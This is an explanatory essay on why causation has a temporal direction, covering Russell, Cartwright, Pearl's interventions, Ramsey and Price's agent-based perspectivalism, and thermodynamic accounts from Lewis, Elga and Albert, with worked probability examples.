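# Whether causal direction depends on the agent, and what that means for AI models of intervention

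## Why is there a puzzle about which way causation runs?

Causation is the relation between an event and whatever brings it about. It has a direction. A spark causes a fire, but the fire does not cause the spark. In ordinary experience, causes come before their effects, and people who want something to happen act beforehand. Philosophers call this the time-asymmetry of causation and find it hard to explain, because the basic laws of physics make almost no distinction between past and future.

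Price and Weslake's *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation* illustrates the problem with a lottery ticket. The draw took place yesterday, the result hasn't been announced, and the ticket holder hopes she has won. It would be absurd for her to do something now to make it more likely that her ticket was drawn. Bribing the official who runs the draw makes sense the day before, but is pointless the day after. The difference can't lie in what she knows, because she knows no more about yesterday's draw than about tomorrow's. Pointing out that yesterday's draw has already happened mostly restates the question, which is why she can't affect something that has already happened.

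### Laws that work in both directions

One might hope to find the answer in physics. Newton's second law for a particle, with a force that depends only on position, reads

m · d²x/dt² = F(x).

Replacing t with −t leaves the equation unchanged, because time enters the left-hand side twice and the two minus signs cancel. If we reverse every velocity at some instant in a motion that obeys the law, the particles retrace their paths, and this backward motion obeys the law too. Physicists call this time-reversal symmetry. A documentary film looks very strange in reverse, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Arrow of Time*, it shows nothing contrary to the fundamental laws.

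The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* distinguishes this property from determinism in both directions, though people sometimes confuse the two. Laws are deterministic in both directions if the complete state of a system at one time fixes its state at every other time, earlier as well as later. Newtonian mechanics, with suitable restrictions on the forces, has both properties. Suppose two billiard balls collide on a frictionless table. If they had started differently, they would have ended differently, and if they had ended differently, they would have started differently. Which statement matters to someone depends on whether they are working forwards from the start or backwards from the finish, but Newton's laws support both equally.

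Time-reversal symmetry isn't quite perfect. Physicists have observed processes that behave differently when one swaps particles for antiparticles and left for right. Any plausible quantum theory stays the same if one makes both swaps and also reverses time, so these processes must violate time-reversal symmetry on its own. But this exception doesn't seem to explain the ticket holder's case, because Newton's laws describe tumbling tickets perfectly well and are the same in both directions of time.

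### Russell against causes

Physics of this kind led Bertrand Russell to conclude, in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), that there are no causes. He wrote that the law of causality is "a relic of a bygone age" that survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly think it is harmless.

Russell's example was gravitation. Given the positions and velocities of the planets at one instant, an astronomer can calculate their positions at any other instant, before or after. Nothing in the calculation is a cause or an effect; "there is merely a formula". On this view, the future determines the past in exactly the sense in which the past determines the future, since "determines" means only that one is a mathematical function of the other.

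Russell anticipated the objection that a cause settles its effect while an effect leaves its cause open, since many different things could have killed a man. He replied that this asymmetry comes from describing the death vaguely and its causes precisely. If the cause is a dose of arsenic and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, a single cause has many possible effects.

He also thought that everyday causes are too small to guarantee their effects, as philosophers require. For example, a man puts a penny in a ticket machine, but an earthquake knocks the machine over before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, the "cause" would have to include the surroundings, and eventually so much of the world that it would never occur twice. Fernandes, in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation*, illustrates the difficulty with twenty-six billiard balls. Newton's laws connect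 the positions and velocities of all the balls at one time with those at another, but they do not single out the arrival of ball A as the cause of the departure of ball B.

Fernandes does not conclude that there are no causes, and she seems right not to. Daffodils and pain don't appear in fundamental physics either, yet we still accept that they exist. Russell's argument depends on the assumption that causation must be fundamental if it exists at all, and we can drop that assumption. The symmetry of the laws is still a problem, because if causation arises from physics at some higher level, something other than the laws must give it a direction.

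Russell came close to the lottery problem himself. He imagined an objector who says that our wishes can affect the future but never the past, and he dismissed this as a tautology, because an effect is by definition later than its cause. In *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, a lecture for the centenary of Russell's paper, Price accepts the definition. But the question remains why it is useless to act now for the sake of something in the past, whatever one calls the relation. Russell's fallback was that people remember the past and not the future. Price finds this a poor explanation, because memory covers only a small part of the past, and people can work out some future events in advance, such as the date of the next eclipse. It works least well for the lottery, since the ticket holder has no memory of the draw.

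### Why agents can't do without causes

The most influential reply to Russell, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), began with a letter she received from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. TIAA wrote that its policyholders live longer on average than people insured by ordinary commercial companies, but that it would not be true to tell her she would live longer if she bought a policy. Cartwright took the difference between these two statements as a plain fact about the world. Buying the policy is an ineffective strategy for living longer, while giving up smoking is an effective one.

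Laws of association describe how often things go together, as policies and long lives do, so they do not capture that difference. Association also has no direction, because if C raises the probability of E, it follows mathematically that E raises the probability of C. So Cartwright agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causes from laws of association, but she denied that we can therefore do without causes.

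Cartwright argues that more statistics alone would not solve the problem, because one must already know some causes to choose which comparisons to make. Comparing policyholders only with other people of the same health and income should make the policy's advantage vanish, but choosing health and income already relies on causal knowledge. Her example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which overall admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Within most departments the gap disappeared, because women tended to apply to the departments that rejected most people. That looks like a defence against the charge of discrimination. If the gap had instead disappeared when someone sorted the applicants by their skill at roller skating, nobody would accept this as a defence, though the arithmetic could be identical. The department matters because applying to a crowded one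 is the kind of thing that causes rejection, and skating isn't.

Cartwright concluded that "the objectivity of strategies requires the objectivity of causal laws." One can accept her point about strategies without accepting that causal laws are a further part of the world, and much of the later debate concerns the difference between these two claims. Price quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who called reconciling her view with Russell's "probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation". Price adds a second problem that Russell had raised, the time-asymmetry of causation.

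### Seeing a barometer fall and making it fall

Since the 1990s researchers have had a precise notation for Cartwright's distinction, thanks largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. A standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* traces to Richard Jeffrey in 1969, has an arrow from air pressure to a barometer and another from air pressure to storms:

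barometer ← pressure → storm

There is no causal arrow between the barometer and the storm. Pressure is a confounder, meaning a factor that influences both what one might manipulate, such as an action, and its apparent outcome.

Suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days and that the barometer falls exactly when pressure is low. Storms follow low pressure 80% of the time and other pressure 10% of the time. Somebody who sees the barometer fall can infer that pressure is low, so

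P(storm | barometer falls) = 0.80.

This is an observational probability. Now suppose that somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down by hand. This is an intervention: she sets the variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl writes it with a "do". On the graph, in the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention amounts to "breaking the arrows" into the variable and leaving every other arrow alone. The needle now carries no information about the pressure, which is low with its ordinary probability of 30%:

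P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31.

That is also the probability of a storm on a day when nobody touches the barometer, so pushing the needle does not change the chance of a storm, even though watching it is very useful for predicting one.

Not every deliberate push counts as an intervention. If the experimenter checks the pressure first and pushes the needle down only on low-pressure days, her pushes will still be correlated with storms, even if she chooses freely. She would do better to decide by tossing a coin. She must also avoid affecting the storm by a route that bypasses the needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes patients who take an ineffective drug and recover because being given a drug cheers them up. The experimenter hands out the drug, and taking it is correlated with recovery, but the drug itself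 doesn't cause the recovery.

Two theories of rational choice correspond to the two kinds of probability. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent should expect on learning that she performs the act, so it weights the value of each outcome by P(outcome | act). Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about and ignores what they merely indicate, so it weights the value of each outcome by P(outcome | do(act)), in Pearl's notation.

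A farmer who wants rain will push the barometer needle down if he takes 0.80 to be the probability of rain after he pushes it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is not to blame for this mistake. The 0.80 figure comes from days when nobody interfered with the needle, and learning that the needle fell because he pushed it gives the farmer different evidence from learning only that it fell. EDT and causal decision theory recommend different choices in harder cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has already filled a box or left it empty based on a prediction of the agent's choice.

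The 0.31 depends on the direction of causation we assumed. Weather records alone do not yield it, because they contain no day on which the barometer fell and the pressure stayed up. We also needed an arrow from pressure to barometer. If we reverse that arrow, so that the barometer drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storms, the graph fits the same records perfectly, but the probability of a storm if somebody pushes the needle down is 0.80.

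The do-operator does not explain causal direction, because anyone who uses it has already drawn the arrows. The formalism doesn't require the arrows to point towards the future, either. Ismael (2023) notes in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* that one can just as well cut a variable's ties to later events and ask what difference changing it would make to earlier ones. The puzzle is why people draw the arrows forwards, and why doing so serves them extremely well.

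### Two quick answers

In the 1730s, David Hume defined a cause as an object that comes before another and next to it, where all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second. On this account, "cause" is just a label for the earlier member of a regular pair, so causes come first by definition and their order needs no further explanation.

Price and Weslake find two faults in it. First, it makes backward causation a contradiction in terms, when the idea seems at worst to be false. People can follow stories about time travel, and physicists have seriously considered theories in which influences run backwards. Einstein's equations for gravity have solutions in which a traveller who never exceeds the speed of light arrives back before she left. Perhaps nothing like this ever happens, but the meaning of the word "cause" doesn't rule it out.

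The other fault seems to me more damaging, and seeing it requires no opinion about time travel. The definition doesn't explain why the ticket holder can't act now to win yesterday's draw. If some act today guaranteed that win, she would have every reason to perform it, whether or not anyone called it a cause. People can also change conventions. Sweden successfully switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, as Fernandes observes, but no country could decide to start influencing last week's events. Ismael, in *Causation in a Physical World*, treats it as a pervasive empirical fact that every known way of bringing something about runs from past to future.

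The opposite answer is that causal direction is a basic feature of reality beyond anything in physics. Price and Weslake call this view hyperrealism, and Field read Cartwright as holding a version of it. It has some intuitive appeal because the present seems to produce the future, and some philosophers think that producing the future is simply what causes and laws do.

But if causal direction is independent of physics, there could be a world physically identical to this one in which all causation runs the other way. Its inhabitants would have the same brain states and would buy their lottery tickets before the draw, as people do here. Nobody could find out which of the two worlds they lived in, and knowing would not change any decision. Fernandes also argues that people could be sensitive to a primitive direction only if it showed up in ordinary physical things, such as the arrangement and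 motion of matter, and that somebody would still have to explain why those things are asymmetric. These arguments mean that adding a primitive direction does not help explain the lottery, though they do not prove that there isn't one.

### What an answer has to do

Both answers fail the same test, which Price and Weslake call the Practical Relevance Constraint. An account of the time-asymmetry of causation should explain why people deliberate about the future and not the past, or should at least "emerge as part of the same package" as that explanation. The account therefore has to identify a feature of the world that both reliably points from earlier to later and matters to somebody deciding what to do.

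Two kinds of answer remain. The first, the third-arrow view, holds that some physical or statistical asymmetry, independent of agents, gives causation its direction. This asymmetry is called the third arrow because it has to link the arrow from cause to effect with the arrow from past to future. The asymmetry doesn't come from the laws, so the view's defenders usually look to thermodynamics, where heat and smoke spread out but don't gather again. To explain that, they turn to the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the observed universe began in a state of extremely low entropy (very roughly, a highly ordered one). They then have to explain why facts about heat and smoke should determine what it makes sense to try to do.

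Causal perspectivalism holds that the distinction between cause and effect reflects the situation of a deliberating agent, much as "left" and "right" reflect where someone is standing. A street has no left side in itself, but a person walking down it can still be wrong about which side is the left. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1929, when he wrote that the general difference between cause and effect seems to arise from the situation of deliberating. Starting from deliberation gives the view an obvious advantage on Price and Weslake's test. However, it has difficulty with the fact that everyone ever observed deliberates in the same direction, and that sparks presumably caused fires long before anyone existed to deliberate about them.

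## How could the direction come from the agent's point of view?

The perspectivalist argument begins with Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929 and published posthumously in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931). Ramsey agreed with Russell that causes are not a basic part of the world, but he didn't conclude that people should stop talking about them. According to Price's *Time for Pragmatism* (2023), Ramsey changed the question from what causation is to why people come to think in causal terms.

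Ramsey proposes that when we think of the past as settled, we mean that a person's present choice is, for that person, "irrelevant to any past event". Other people can treat the choice as a sign of the past, and so can she when she looks back on it later. Ramsey limits the claim to a person's own choice because other present events can affect how likely past events are. A wet pavement, for example, makes it more likely that it rained in the night.

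Beebee (2015), in *Causation, Projection, Inference, and Agency*, explains the idea with a bet. Somebody backed a horse yesterday, hasn't checked the result, and thinks it 25% likely that the horse won. She can now tear up her betting slip, book a holiday that she could afford only with the winnings, or make a wish. Whichever act A she considers,

P(horse won | A) = P(horse won) = 0.25.

She can decide to look up the result, which will move her probability that the horse won to nearly 0 or nearly 1, but she can't choose which. A friend who sees her tear up the slip may well infer that the horse lost, since people usually tear up losing slips. She can't infer this herself, because she knows she hasn't looked.

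Ramsey needed to bring in agency because inference alone does not give causation a direction. Beebee points out that a driver reasons from cause to effect when she presses the brake to stop, and a householder reasons from effect to cause when the sound of breaking glass makes him suspect an intruder. Both inferences are good, so if causation were only a habit of inferring one event from another, nothing would make the intruder the cause and the noise the effect.

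Ramsey also considered the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy tends to increase. He rejected it as an account of what people mean by cause and effect, because they had to discover the law by observation. That isn't a very strong reason, since people also had to discover that water is H₂O, even though they had been talking about H₂O whenever they talked about water.

### Agent probabilities

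In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price built a theory of causation on Ramsey's idea, in a paper called *Causation as a Secondary Quality*. They started from agent probabilities, which are probabilities as somebody deciding what to do would assess them. The agent probability of E given C is the probability of E given that an agent freely brings C about. Roughly, C causes E when

P_agent(E | C) > P_agent(E | not C).

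Someone deciding whether to push a barometer needle down thinks a storm is equally likely either way, so on this theory, pushing the needle doesn't cause storms. In *The practical arrow*, Price recalls that this was how the theory avoided the problem of spurious correlations, which other attempts to define causes by probability face.

Pearl's do-operator works on a graph whose causal arrows are already given, whereas Menzies and Price hoped to derive the arrows from the agent's probabilities. Critics object that the account relies on the idea of "bringing about" something, which is already causal. Menzies and Price replied that people learn this idea by doing things, much as they learn "red" by seeing red things.

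An agent must make decisions, not just observe herself. Price illustrates this with the film *Wings of Desire*, in which invisible angels follow the people of Berlin around. He imagines an angel sitting on one Berliner's shoulder and trying to predict what she will do. Even if its presence unsettles her and makes its predictions wrong, the angel isn't deciding anything. It is trying to fit its beliefs to the world, whereas a person making a decision tries to fit the world to what she wants.

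Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to pick a certain kind of doughnut. If the woman picks that kind, the angel can take her choice as evidence that she grew up there. But it would be silly for her to pick it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up.

### What a deliberator holds fixed

In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argues that causal concepts depend on the situation of a deliberating agent. He describes this situation in abstract terms, and repeats the description in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014). A deliberator's options are all the things she thinks she can make true. Her direct options are those under her immediate control, and her indirect options are the ends she thinks she can achieve by choosing suitably among the direct ones. Price calls everything else a fixture.

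Ramsey gives the example of a man who decides not to eat a cake because he thinks it will make him ill. Eating the cake is a direct option, and being ill tonight is an indirect one. The recipe, yesterday's lunch and tomorrow's weather are fixtures, which means only that he doesn't treat them as up to him in this decision. A fixture can lie in the future, as the weather does, and he needn't know anything about it.

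Some of the fixtures are things the man already knows. Others are things he could in principle find out before he chooses. He may not know whether the cake contains nuts, for example, but he can ask the baker. In symbols,

known ⊆ knowable ⊆ fixtures.

Price puts everything knowable among the fixtures because, he argues, nothing can be both an input to a deliberation and something that the same deliberation decides. Suppose the man says, while still making up his mind, that he knows he will leave the cake alone. If he can still decide either way, he can eat the cake and make his statement false, so he doesn't know it yet. In Price's words, "Control trumps a claim to knowledge". If he does know it, he has nothing left to deliberate about.

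The same reasoning covers indirect options. Suppose the ticket holder believes that whistling this afternoon would make hers the winning ticket in yesterday's draw, and also that she can phone the lottery office first. Whatever the office tells her, she can then whistle or keep quiet, and the result will stay the same. So if she can learn the result before choosing whether to whistle, she can't also think of whistling as the way to settle it.

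This scheme doesn't mention the past or the future, only "before", which Price takes to mean earlier in the deliberator's own experience. It gives us a fixed past only if we add that people can find out about past events before they choose, and mostly can't find out about the results of choosing in the same way. That is generally true, but nobody could check every past event in time, and the scheme doesn't automatically count the uncheckable ones as fixtures. This leaves room for a few strange cases in which a choice seems to bear on the past.

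On Price's account, acting means moving something from the options to the fixtures. An intervention is the same thing, because it fixes something that wasn't already fixed.

### Either I don't do it, or it happens

Ramsey noticed that when somebody who is deliberating thinks "If I do p, q will result", her thought amounts to "Either not-p or q". It differs from an ordinary either-or statement because she isn't trying to discover whether p is true. She can make it true or false. Price and Weslake turn this observation into an argument. Consider somebody who is wondering whether to set her alarm clock, and who believes:

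Either I do not set the alarm, or it rings at seven.

She hasn't decided about the alarm, and she doesn't think it will ring regardless. She believes the statement because of the connection between its halves, and if she learned that one half was false, she would infer the other. Price and Weslake call a belief of this kind an action-linked inferential disjunction. People have vast numbers of them in which the outcome comes later than the act. Here is an attempt at one in which the outcome comes earlier:

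Either I do not set the alarm, or I slept well last night.

A person has no reason to believe this unless she already believes she slept well or has already decided to leave the alarm alone. Price and Weslake think beliefs that link an action to an earlier outcome are rare, and perhaps unknown outside peculiar examples.

They find this asymmetry promising because they can describe it without causal vocabulary. "Either-or" means only that at least one half is true, and the whole pattern concerns what a person believes about the actual world. If we could also explain the pattern without mentioning causes, we might be able to explain causal direction without circular reasoning.

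The pattern also explains why real conflicts between EDT and CDT are rare and rather contrived. In principle, EDT could constantly recommend acting for the sake of past outcomes, which would conflict with CDT. According to Price and Weslake, this rarely happens because even purely evidential deliberation nearly always concerns the future.

### The medallion

One might guess that deliberation has nothing to do with it, and that small present facts simply carry more information about the future than about the past. Price and Weslake have a counterexample. Somebody finds a silver medallion in the sand and believes:

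Either the medallion does not bear the tiny inscription "CG 1753", or this beach is the last resting place of Captain Greybeard.

The inscription is tiny and in front of her, while the captain's fate is a large event from centuries ago. Forensic scientists routinely rely on statements like this, since a small difference in the evidence can point to a very different history.

Some invented numbers make the example more definite. Suppose the finder thinks there is a 1% chance that Greybeard ended up on this beach. If he did, a medallion found here has a 50% chance of bearing the inscription. If he didn't, the chance is one in ten thousand. Reading the inscription raises her probability that this is Greybeard's beach to

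(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.98.

Now suppose she hasn't looked at the medallion's surface yet, and she has an engraving tool in her bag, so she can make sure it bears the inscription by this evening. The probability that this is Greybeard's beach, given that she engraves the letters herself, is still 1%. She can no longer believe the either-or statement about this evening's medallion, because she can make its first half false without learning anything about Greybeard.

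The inference about the future hardly changes. If reading those letters would excite a museum curator, freshly cut ones will excite him too, provided the engraver is good.

Price and Weslake attribute the difference to when deliberation happens. People deliberate only about future acts, so deliberation always comes just before the act. If the finder thinks of the inscription as something she chooses to put there, she thinks of it as having a particular and unusual history, so she can no longer treat it as evidence of what happened in 1753. No deliberation comes between the inscription and later events, so people can draw the ordinary inferences about those events.

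### From choices to causes in general

Price uses his doughnut example to show how this could give a bare correlation a direction. Suppose that growing up in Berlin is reliably correlated with craving doughnuts later in life. The correlation is symmetric, so to find out which is the cause, we imagine an agent controlling each in turn. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the craving appears later as usual. If an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, there is no longer any guarantee that the adult grew up in Berlin. Only the first intervention preserves the correlation, so the childhood causes the craving. In both cases, the agent intervenes just before the thing she controls, because human agents can't intervene in any other way.

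One difficulty is that past events influence an agent's deliberation. A woman may want a doughnut because her childhood gave her the taste, but the argument requires her to treat her choice as independent of such influences. Price makes this requirement explicit in *The Direction of Causation* (1992), where the crucial asymmetry is that agents take their actions to be statistically independent of everything except what they come to call the effects. It is unclear whether deliberation explains this independence or the agent just assumes it.

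Price answers that the usual correlations don't hold when someone chooses for a peculiar reason. If the woman picks the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, she isn't picking it out of a taste for it, so the correlation between that taste and growing up in Berlin no longer applies to her. This seems right for the doughnut case, but it is less convincing where the correlation holds even among people who reason exactly as she does, as in Newcomb's problem.

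The medallion example raises another difficulty. New letters impress the curator as much as old ones because what happens after an act depends on the state of things once the agent has acted, and hardly at all on how that state came about. This is true of our world, but it is already a difference between past and future, and it doesn't obviously come from deliberation. A defender of the third-arrow view will say that it comes from thermodynamics.

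Price and Weslake concede that the Past Hypothesis may be needed to explain why there are deliberators who face one way in time. They reply that it may equally be needed to explain why there are creatures who can tell left from right, yet the meaning of "left" has nothing to do with the early universe. This is a fair point about what "cause" means, but it doesn't show that deliberation alone, without physics, could produce the asymmetry.

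The argument also has to cover causes that nobody chose. Ramsey thought that we extend the idea to other people partly by analogy, knowing that they can't affect the past from their point of view because we can't from ours. Price and Weslake suggest that when people ask what would have happened if a bridge had collapsed, they treat the collapse rather like a possible act and hold everything before it fixed. Holding the past fixed would then be folk physics, a rule of thumb that became ingrained in our ancestors because it suited creatures who deliberate as we do. This is plausible, but they only sketch it, and they admit that there is not yet a convincing history of how causal concepts grew out of deliberation.

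### Agents who face the other way

Price also argues that causation has no single true direction for human agents to have found, which does not follow from the points above. He imagines agents in a region of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite temporal direction. They would remember what we call later events and deliberate about what we call earlier ones. Since "before" means earlier in the deliberator's own experience, their fixtures would include much of our future. Price argues that they would disagree with us about which of two correlated events is the cause, and that neither party would be wrong.

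Menzies and Price suggested in 1993 that beings would have a different view of causation only if they were unable to act at all, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett once imagined. Price now says that he and Menzies were mistaken.

His claim is most plausible for a simple physical system. Suppose both kinds of agent watch an asteroid swing past a planet. We say that a nudge before the encounter would have changed the asteroid's course afterwards. The reversed agents say that a nudge on what we call the outgoing side would have changed its course on what we call the incoming side. Newton's laws support both statements equally, and it is hard to see what fact about the asteroid could make only one of them right.

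The reversed region is not enough to show that causal direction comes from the agent. By our clocks, smoke there gathers into fires, so a third-arrow theorist who thinks that causation follows entropy will also say that causes in that region come later than their effects. To separate the two views, we need agents whose own direction in time differs from that of the things they act on.

Price proposes one such case, in which people intervene in a virtual world whose entropy runs opposite to their own. A player presses a key while the fragments of a broken cup are flying together on the screen. The cup will form only if every fragment arrives at exactly the right moment, so almost anything she does will spoil it. In her own time, she will see the damage after pressing the key, so she will count it as an effect of pressing it. This suggests that the agent's direction matters more than the virtual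 world's. But the third-arrow theorist can reasonably reply that the computer running the game warms up in the ordinary way, and that the real causal process is in the computer.

### Foreigners and wormholes

Price compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on the two sides of a border mean the same thing by "foreigner", and each side correctly applies it to the other. Foreigners exist, people can have false beliefs about them, and scientists can study where they live. But travellers still learn something when they discover that the locals regard *them* as the foreigners. Price adds that a society without tribes or nations would have no use for the word, and he thinks beings that never acted would likewise have no use for the full idea of a cause.

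This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distinction drawn from a point of view must be illusory or useless. For example, a city map doesn't help a walker who doesn't know where "here" is on it. But the comparison gives no reason to believe that the distinction between cause and effect is drawn from a point of view. Ismael (2016), in *How do causes depend on us?*, thinks Price has found something important but that he misdescribes it with his favourite examples. She distinguishes several ways a concept can depend on its users, and argues that causation depends on them in a different way from the concepts in those examples.

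Price also gives a more everyday example, borrowed from the philosopher James Woodward. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. Nobody holds a stranger in a distant city responsible, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought some. In Price's terms, people treat the behaviour of distant strangers as a fixture, but somebody with other interests might treat it as an option. So speakers can differ about what they count as a cause. But none of them will say that the death caused the lack of antibiotics, so the example doesn't support the idea that causal direction could be reversed.

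The wormhole example is meant to describe a place where the causal direction really is unsettled. Suppose that a distant region connects with ours only through two wormholes, which are tunnels between far-apart parts of spacetime. Someone sends one of a pair of matched clocks through each tunnel, and on the far side the two clocks run in opposite temporal directions. Nothing settles which of them is right. What a visitor could do in that region, and what it would affect, depends on which tunnel she takes. Price concludes that people's causal claims about places they can't reach are provisional. He compares this with asking whether it is night *now* on a distant planet, which seemed a clear question until relativity implied that the answer depends on a frame of reference.

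This is awkward for anyone who thinks causation everywhere must run the same way as it does here, but easier for a third-arrow theorist. She can check whether the stars in that region emit or absorb light, by either clock, and infer the direction of causation from that. If there are no stars or other such differences, she can say the region has no causal direction. Price will answer that a visitor could still make plans there, and that her plans would run in one direction.

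### Three claims under one name

Some of the disagreement about perspectivalism comes from treating three separate claims as one. The most modest is that agency explains why people have causal concepts, and many of Price's opponents accept something like it. Woodward, who defines causes by what would change under an intervention, agrees that people developed the concept because they could manipulate some things by manipulating others. But he insists that the relations they discovered this way would hold even if no people existed.

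A bolder claim is that agency explains why causation has the direction it has. Dummett accepted much of the modest claim, since he thought that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting from their own voluntary actions. He rejected the bolder one because he thought that causal asymmetry is an objective feature of nature, which even an intelligent tree would notice. If the world ran backwards, the tree would see an apple roll along the ground, gather speed and leap up to a branch, and would find such events much easier to explain by what came after them.

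The most radical claim is that agents facing the other way in time would be just as right to call our effects causes as we are to call them effects. This doesn't follow from the bolder claim, because deliberation may be how people recognize an asymmetry that exists whether or not anyone deliberates. Jason DeWitt defends a position of this general sort, in which people identify causes according to human concerns but the causal relation is objective. He argues that Price's case for perspectivalism rests on an unacceptable premise.

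The argument for the bolder claim depends mainly on two steps. The first is that nobody can treat something as an input to a decision while also deciding it, which is close to a point of logic and hard to dispute. The second is that a deliberator learns nothing new about the past from her own choice. This is much easier to challenge, and even Price and Weslake allow marginal exceptions.

The word "foreigner" is an example of a perspectival word, but it doesn't support either step of the argument. The reversed agents and the wormholes show what follows if we accept that deliberation supplies the causal direction. A third-arrow theorist can redescribe most of these cases in terms of entropy. She will find the asteroid harder, because a single body moving past a planet has no entropy gradient for the causal direction to follow.

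## Does thermodynamics give causation its direction instead?

The best-known version of the third-arrow view began without any thermodynamics. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that, roughly, one event causes a second if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers call statements about what would have happened counterfactuals, and these can easily make earlier events depend on later ones. One might say that if there had been no forest fire, there can't have been a spark, which makes the spark depend on the fire as much as the fire depends on the spark. Lewis needed a reading of counterfactuals on which later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Stipulating that the past stays the same whenever someone imagines a change would, as Price and Weslake explain, have repeated Hume's mistake of ruling out backward causation by definition.

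In 1979, Lewis proposed a solution that compares possible worlds. Suppose a camper strikes a match at noon and starts a fire. To work out what would have happened otherwise, Lewis looks for the world most like ours in which she doesn't strike it. If our laws are deterministic, a world with exactly our past can differ from ours at noon only if something in it breaks our laws. Lewis calls this a miracle.

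In one candidate, everything matches our world until just before noon, when a few neurons in the camper's brain fire differently. Events then follow the laws, and no fire starts. In another, everything matches our world from just after noon onwards, and the laws determine what came earlier. Lewis thought that the second world would need a far bigger miracle. Just after noon, it contains a burnt match, some smoke, light travelling into space, and a camper who remembers striking the match. The miracle has to produce all of these without a lit match, and they soon spread over a wide area. So the first world, which shares our past, is more like ours.

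Lewis believed this difference in miracles reflected a general fact, which he called the asymmetry of overdetermination. A determinant of an event is a minimal set of conditions that, given the laws, guarantees that the event occurs. He thought the striking of the match has very few determinants before noon and a great many after noon, when the smoke or the light would be enough by itself. He ended the paper by regretting that he didn't know how this asymmetry was connected with entropy.

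### Counting the ways a gas can be

The connection depends on an argument by the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Picture a box with two chambers and 100 gas particles. The macrostate of the gas is what someone can see without tracking particles, such as how many are on each side. A microstate specifies every particle exactly. Entropy measures how many microstates share a macrostate:

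S = k ln W,

where W is that number and k is Boltzmann's constant. If we look only at which chamber each particle is in, there is exactly one way for all 100 to be on the left, so the entropy is zero. There are about 10²⁹ ways to have fifty on each side, which gives an entropy of about 67k.

If a gas starts out unevenly spread, nearly all the microstates it could be in lead to a more even spread later. This seems to explain why gases spread out, why ice melts in a warm drink, and why entropy increases in general.

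Boltzmann's colleague Josef Loschmidt saw that the counting argument applies equally to both directions of time. Every microstate of the uneven gas has a counterpart with all the velocities reversed, whose future is the original's past run backwards. So if nearly all the microstates lead to a more even gas later, nearly all of them must also have come from a more even gas earlier. If we relied on counting alone, we would conclude that a half-melted ice cube was more melted ten minutes ago.

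The Past Hypothesis rules out this conclusion. Once we assume it, we count only microstates whose histories began in a low-entropy state. Among these, a half-melted ice cube nearly always comes from a bigger one.

Elga used Loschmidt's point against Lewis in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000). Suppose somebody cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00 and it is cooked by 8:05. Most microstates compatible with the kitchen at 8:05 have pasts in which nobody cracked an egg and the cooked egg formed by itself in the pan. The actual microstate is an exception, but slightly changing a few molecules is enough to turn it into one of the majority. So a single tiny miracle gives a world that matches ours from 8:05 onwards but in which nobody cracked the egg.

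Such a world doesn't need a separate miracle for each trace, although Lewis thought it did. The laws, run backwards from the altered state, produce the shell in the bin, the smell in the kitchen and the cook's memory through coordinated molecular motions. The traces and the laws together don't determine that anyone cracked an egg, and they make it overwhelmingly likely only if we also assume the Past Hypothesis. According to Field, Lewis came to think that overdetermination was a statistical matter. One can repair his account by counting a violation of the second law of thermodynamics as a large departure from our world, but then the second law supplies the direction.

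### A trunk with many branches

The philosophers David Albert, Douglas Kutach and Barry Loewer explicitly start from the Past Hypothesis, although Kutach has since given up the view. *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2022) describes Albert's version as the most influential account of why counterfactuals are asymmetric. Albert treats the Past Hypothesis as a fundamental law, so he holds it fixed, like any other law, when asking what would have happened.

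To work out what would have happened if the woman with a ticket in yesterday's lottery draw had whistled just now, we keep the present macrostate the same except for the whistle, and look for the likely histories that obey the laws and begin with low entropy. The whistle might startle a cyclist, and a good deal could be different an hour later. But the lottery office has a written record of the winning number, and given a low-entropy beginning, nearly every history that contains such a record also contains the draw it describes. So the result of the draw stays the same whether she whistles or not.

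Albert says that the present contains many more "causal handles" on the future than on the past, where a causal handle is something small and local that someone could change to affect something bigger. Loewer pictures possible histories as a tree, with a single trunk in the past and branches spreading into the future. This explanation is attractive because it uses only an assumption that physics already needs and applies directly to the ticket holder's problem.

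The philosopher Mathias Frisch has argued that the picture should often be a web instead of a tree. Suppose all the gas in our box started in either the left or the right chamber and has since spread evenly through both. A microstate that came from the left can be almost identical to one that came from the right. In that case, a tiny change to the gas now would mean that it had started on the other side, and the account implies that the change affects a large, visible event in the past. Price and Weslake report that Frisch thinks such cases are common, because systems that settle into equilibrium lose the visible signs of how they began.

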